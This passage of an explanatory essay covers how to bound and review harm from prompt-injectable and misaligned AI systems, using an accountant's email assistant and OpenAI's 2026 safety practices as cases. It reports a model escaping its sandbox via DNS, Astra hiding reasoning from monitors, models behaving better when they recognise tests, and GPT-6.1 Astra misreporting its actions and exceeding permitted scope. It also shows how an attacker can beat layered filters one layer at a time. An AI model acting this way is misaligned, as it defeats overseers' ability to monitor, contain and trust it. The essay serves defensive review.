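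Suppose that 2% of attacks are forged bills that imitate a real supplier's. The detector finds no suspicious instruction, the model treats the bill as ordinary, and the accountant recognises the supplier's name. All three safeguards fail for the same reason. For the other 98% of attacks, they fail independently as before. The combined failure rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, which is about 0.021, or 21 in 1,000.

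The rare shared cause makes the system 21 times as likely to fail and accounts for almost all the remaining risk. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the failure rate only from 21 to 20 in 1,000, while halving the share of convincing forgeries from 2% to 1% would lower it to 11 in 1,000. The accountant would therefore gain more by checking account numbers against a list she made earlier than by buying another detector. That check can also fail, but not because a bill is well written.

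Nobody has measured the 2%, and a real defender will rarely know the figure. Designers can still look for shared causes by asking what information each safeguard relies on and who supplies it. With blackbird, the hostile processor supplied the addresses that the Enclave checked. Two AI models from one developer may be vulnerable to the same attack.

Multiplying failure rates also assumes that the attacker has to beat all the layers at once. If he can see which layer stopped him, he may be able to work on them one at a time. A three-digit combination lock has 1,000 settings, but if each wheel clicks at the right number, a thief needs at most 30 tries. Similarly, if three layers each miss 10% of attacks, an attacker who could find wording that passes each layer separately, and then combine it, would need about 30 attempts on average instead of 1,000. A system that tells users why it rejected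 their message makes this easier.

### When a low probability is enough

For many harms, the accountant can accept a low probability without a ceiling. If an attacker gets the rebuilt assistant to show her a false summary once or twice a year, she loses a few minutes each time opening the original message. Each incident is small and correctable and doesn't make the next one worse, so she can multiply the number of incidents by their average cost and decide whether the assistant still saves her money.

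That calculation is less helpful when one incident could end the business. Suppose a leak of every client's records would cost her $2 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year. She could afford the average loss of $2,000 a year, but in most years she would lose nothing, and a leak would cost her everything. A larger firm or an insurer with many such clients could spread the loss, unless one new attack hit them all at once.

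She needs a ceiling on a loss when she could not survive or undo it, or when an attacker can choose the number of attempts, because repeated attempts can turn a small probability of success into a large one. For private records, she can set the ceiling by limiting how many a model can read. The model that drafts her replies has only one client's records, so a successful attack through one draft can expose at most that client's records, which would still be a serious leak.

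The accountant can keep most tax returns away from the model, but harmful information the model learned in training, such as knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, is in the weights that every session uses.

A payment cap of $200 a day limits the loss from theft to $200 a day, because every stolen dollar adds the same amount. A daily limit on a model's answers doesn't limit harm in the same way, because the harm from dangerous instructions doesn't grow steadily with the number of words or answers. Someone may learn nothing new from a thousand pages, then get the step he was missing from one short answer. A developer that allows each user ten answers a day therefore cannot say how much harm those ten answers could do.

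The developer also cannot take an answer back, whereas a bank can sometimes reverse a payment and the accountant can stop a theft after the first day. Someone who has received useful instructions can copy them for people who then don't need the model. Closing his account prevents further questions but does not affect those copies.

Developers can make a harmful answer less likely and reduce the number of people who can ask for one. Something outside the model may also limit the harm, for instance if the instructions require materials or laboratory skills that the person cannot get. But developers do not control that limit and may not know when someone has found a way around it.

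## Testing a claimed bound and deciding when it is not enough

Someone eventually has to accept or reject the claim that outside limits contain a flaw. For the accountant's assistant, this might be the insurer who covers the accountant against clients' claims. The reviewer usually did not build the system and cannot judge how the model works inside. But she can ask for a written statement of the bound, the conditions it depends on, and who or what enforces it. She can then test whether the bound can be broken.

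### Six questions for a reviewer

It saves work to ask these in order, because a limit that nothing enforces needs no further examination.

1. Who enforces each limit? A good answer names a program, a person or a physical fact. The claim fails if the answer is the model itself, or an instruction to it. AISI's agents had only their instructions to keep them within the exercise.
2. Can the flawed part configure or influence the enforcer? The sign of failure is an enforcer that relies on settings or descriptions supplied by the flawed part, as the Enclave did when blackbird defeated it. Apple did better elsewhere. Trail of Bits notes that switching on an iPhone's debugging features forces the Enclave to change the secret key that it combines with the passcode. The owner's data then becomes permanently unreadable, so an attacker who takes that route destroys what he came for.
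3. Does a second known flaw remove the limit? Be suspicious of a claim that considers the first flaw alone. Blackbird, for example, removed a protection that checkm8 alone could not. The reviewer should ask for the known flaws in each enforcer, and what the bound becomes if an attacker uses one.
4. Does a new product, tool or connection change the preconditions? A claim that names a chip or a model but no product is a bad sign, and so is an undated list of tools. "Requires physical access" meant much less on a T2 Mac than on a phone.
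5. Does the limit expire? Some limits depend on time, such as restricted access to a model that competitors will soon match. The claim fails if such a limit has no end date.
6. Would anyone notice a breach? The warning sign here is that the only evidence of safety is a lack of complaints. Trail of Bits wrote in 2019 that nobody could detect the use of checkm8 itself, only its side effects, such as modified software. The forensic tools that followed were designed to leave as few of those as possible.

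Noticing a breach limits the harm only if someone can stop it in time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rule OpenAI adopted in August. Its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

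In practice OpenAI has sometimes been faster. On 20 September a model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if researchers didn't build an off switch into the job.

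These times are short enough to interrupt an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took days, but far too long to stop an assistant from emailing a tax return, which takes a second. Monitoring suits harms that build up gradually, but the accountant also needs a program that blocks a single irreversible act before it happens.

Monitors can also fail the second question, since many of them read the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that it found this mostly by instructing the model to hide. Still, a reviewer should give less weight to a monitor if the model being monitored can control what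 the monitor reads.

### Attackers who know the defence

A developer's own test report often uses a fixed list of known attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed that passing such a test can be weak evidence that a defense works. The reviewer should ask for a test in which the attackers have the design documents, see the result of each attempt and can change their approach. These attackers should also be as capable as the ones the product will face, which means repeating the test when stronger models appear.

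OpenAI now tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models attack it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), these models try to reach the internet, get past security boundaries, and contact agents that OpenAI means to keep apart. OpenAI had done little to prevent such contact before July. Under its training guidelines, reported in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the attacks should cover every service a model could touch and use versions of the model saved partway through training.

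Such tests show that today's models could not escape by the routes they tried. A more capable model may find another route, so reports of the result should name the attacking model and give the test date.

Safeguards that pass every test may still fail sometimes. In Anthropic's browser tests, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with safeguards on. If the safeguards really failed 2.3% of the time and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result. By the same reasoning, after 15,000 attempts without a leak, the highest plausible failure rate is about 0.02%. Both figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, and an attacker can try other kinds.

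A model may also behave better in a test than in use because it recognises the test. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking this and setting thresholds at which it would block a run. This problem affects any claim that relies on the model's good behaviour. It matters much less for a program that checks a recipient's address, since the program works the same way in a test as in use.

### Testing as if the model were already deceived

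Limits outside the model are easier to test. The tester replaces the model with a script that returns the worst output the surrounding programs could receive. The tester doesn't have to find a successful prompt injection, because the test assumes that someone already has. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues aim for this kind of security, in which the system stays secure even though its model remains vulnerable.

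For the accountant's sorting model, the script might return a label that is not on the list, return a summary containing a link, request a client's file, or ask for a thousand fee sheets in a minute. The program should refuse each of these every time. If it sends even one file to a stranger, the bound is false, whereas a successful prompt injection against a model would only change the estimate of how often such attacks succeed.

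The result also remains useful when the developer replaces the model, because the script didn't depend on which model it was imitating. But the test can't find harm caused by actions the programs permit. A false summary with a valid label would pass every check, so the reviewer has to list the permitted actions separately and ask what a hostile person could do with them.

### Checking isolation before a run

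Anthropic's models reached real companies because nobody had confirmed that the connection was closed. A short program can check this from inside the sandbox before the agent starts. It tries to connect to an outside address, look up a website name, reach each internal service and read another agent's files. The run begins only if every forbidden attempt fails.

The September breach is a reason to test indirect routes. A check that only tried to load a web page could pass on a machine that still leaked through DNS. Settings also change, so the check has to run again during long jobs and after any maintenance.

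Help Net Security reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused jobs that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, and assessed each one before letting it resume. In August, many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to machines that met the new standard. In September, a model found the DNS gap anyway. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. By November, it had adopted the simpler rule of training frontier models with no live internet access.

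### When to look again

A bound describes a system at a particular time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment, and set conditions for halting if the safeguards are insufficient. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released to the public and, for some risks, models used only inside the company. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI commits under EU rules to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk.

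Six months is a long time at the current pace of releases, so a date is useful mainly as a backstop, for changes that nobody noticed. These events should prompt an earlier review:

- the developer replaces or retrains the model
- someone connects a new tool, account or source of data
- a researcher publishes a flaw in an enforcer, or a new kind of attack
- a similar product suffers a breach
- the person who approves actions leaves, or stops reading them

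### Safety cases

Engineers in some industries have to write this kind of argument down. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A bound can be one claim in a safety case, supported by test results. Because the case applies only to a given context, the developer has to state its preconditions.

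*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the method for companies that develop the most advanced models, and excluded companies that build products on someone else's model, as the developer of the accountant's assistant does. The model developer's own safety case could not cover the assistant, because the model developer does not know which files the assistant can open.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for something similar before training as well as release. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of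 capability brings unexpected behaviour.

OpenAI's guidelines cover a model's training, containment and monitoring. Some of the most useful parts concern the people who review a training run. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, a member of another team has to write a dissent report looking for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. A research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist can then each veto the run. If an urgent alert goes unanswered past its deadline, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run when a new security flaw might invalidate the safety case.

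The people who write a safety argument often want the project to go ahead, and a dissent report is a good remedy for that. But everyone with a veto is a senior employee of the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He also wants OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to break out of its sandbox as an incident, even if the attempt fails. That seems right, since a blocked attempt is evidence that the model's training has failed and that only the sandbox is preventing harm.

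He says the guidelines are far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. There is little evidence either way. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them, and they do not cover deployment. Syed and colleagues propose a broader scheme that runs from a system's specification to its monitoring in use, with a decision point at each phase, but say that nobody has tested it yet.

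### Tighten, train or withhold

A reviewer who finds that a bound fails can ask the developer for tighter limits or more training, or can refuse the product. Developers and researchers disagree about which of these to trust most.

The argument for placing limits outside the flawed component is that a defender can explain why they work and check that they do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that training gives some protection but no guarantees. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to stop small changes to a picture from fooling image-recognition systems, and they have not solved the problem. In the paper's view, a developer should assume that the model can be fooled and make sure that little harm results. Apple did the equivalent for the iPhone X, making its owners safer from checkm8 without removing the flaw.

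Outside limits are weakest where the harm is hard to distinguish from the product's normal work. A program that blocks emails to unknown addresses can't detect wrong advice in an email it allows. An agent meant for varied and unpredictable tasks also needs broad access, and each permission increases the maximum harm it could do.

OpenAI relies more on training for this reason. It calls alignment, meaning training a model to act as people intend, the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model itself, and describes monitoring as an additional layer. During research, its sandboxes provide most of the protection. Once employees and customers use a model for real work, it has more access, and OpenAI depends more on the model behaving well. There is evidence that training helps. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half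 as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Halving the number of flags is an improvement that someone running thousands of low-stakes tasks should want, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the harm. The flags also came from the developer's own monitoring, so an outsider has to trust both the model's training and the developer's measurement of it.

Refusing to deploy makes most sense when neither of the other choices can keep a severe and irreversible harm acceptably unlikely. A developer can release a model later if the worries prove unfounded, but cannot recall weapon-making instructions that someone has already copied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this principle by barring OpenAI from deploying a model with High capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards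 during development, even if OpenAI plans no release.

The objections are that users lose a valuable product and that a less careful competitor may supply one instead. OpenAI says its pause hurt its competitive position, and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards that would require a company to prove its safeguards are adequate whenever its models are about to pass a set level of capability. For the first such level, they want the test to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They leave open who would enforce the standards.

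thezvi suggests a way to decide how much experimental harm to tolerate. If the damage were bounded well within OpenAI's ability to pay, and OpenAI did pay, he would accept some of it. He would judge unbounded damage very differently. A reviewer can apply the same test to a product, as long as the people who would suffer the harm are the ones who receive the money.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

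OpenAI faced this choice in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do, without checking back, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

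Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the model's perfect record on a test of whether models stay within scope when given difficult or impossible tasks. The next version in the same line was less reliable about this kind of limit. Good behaviour in one version is weak evidence of good behaviour in the next, so a reviewer should treat an update as a new model.

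The regression may have come with an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within scope. An agent can treat a missing permission as another obstacle to push through.

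OpenAI could have tried to release the model with tighter limits, but that would have been difficult in ChatGPT and Codex, where users decide which accounts and files to connect. Requiring a person to approve the next step would fail the second question if the model misreports its actions, because a person who relies on those reports can't enforce the limit well.

OpenAI withheld the model but kept its base model for further reinforcement learning. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after announcing the decision, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had done something similar on a smaller scale that summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that earlier tests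 had missed. It turned those failures into new tests, retrained the model, added monitoring of whole sessions, and restored limited access.

The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes withhold a finished model for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence that the company would do so at great expense. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, since users would not have liked the model. Outsiders also have only OpenAI's account of the test results and of how bad they had to be to prevent a release.

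A reviewer's choice depends mostly on how the harm would happen. If it can happen only through a tool, a file or a payment, tightening the limit is usually best, though the product loses a function. Training is reasonable for frequent, minor failures that people can correct. If the harm would be severe and would come from the model's answer itself, or from access the product needs to work, the reviewer should refuse approval until the developer has better evidence than a lower failure rate on its own tests.

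### The email assistant on one page

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list three suitable designs for an email and calendar assistant: plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute. The accountant's rebuilt assistant takes the same approach, since the model that plans actions never reads a stranger's message. Her insurer's assessment might look like this.

| Item | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept for sorting mail, sending fee sheets, drafting replies and carrying out her own instructions, on the conditions below. Reject the original assistant, which could send any file to anyone. |
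| Flaw | Prompt injection, treated as permanent. |
| Claimed bound | A stranger's email can cause at most one fee sheet and one false summary. A client's email can also corrupt a draft, written with access to that client's records only. |
| Enforcers | The mail program controls labels, recipients and the number of fee sheets. The file system opens one client's folder at a time. The accountant reads every draft, and opens the original before acting on a summary. |
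| Influence over them | The models cannot change the programs. They can mislead the accountant, which is the weakest point. |
| Second flaw | A thief in a client's mailbox could request documents in the client's name, so she telephones before sending records to a new address. A flaw in the mail program would void the bound. |
| New connections | Adding a bank account, a web browser or a memory that lasts between sessions voids the bound. |
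| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if the model, the tools or the programs change. |
| Detection | The mail program keeps a log that no model can edit. Each week she compares it with what she approved, and checks ten summaries against the original messages. |
| Tests before use | A script replaces each model and requests forbidden files, recipients and labels. A hired attacker works with the full design. A check confirms that the sorting and drafting models cannot reach the network. |
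| Remaining harm | Wasted time, a missed appointment, or wrong advice in a draft that she fails to correct. |

She is most likely to break the condition on new connections. Syed and colleagues rank managing financial accounts two risk tiers above writing drafts that a person reviews, and they warn against applying the lower tier's safeguards to the higher one. If she later wants the assistant to pay bills, the insurer should start a new assessment.

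The insurer should also ask how she works on a busy day in tax season. If she says she would act on the summaries without opening the emails, she is not enforcing that part of the bound, and a false deadline in a summary could reach her clients. The developer could then remove the summaries and have the program show only the label and the original email.
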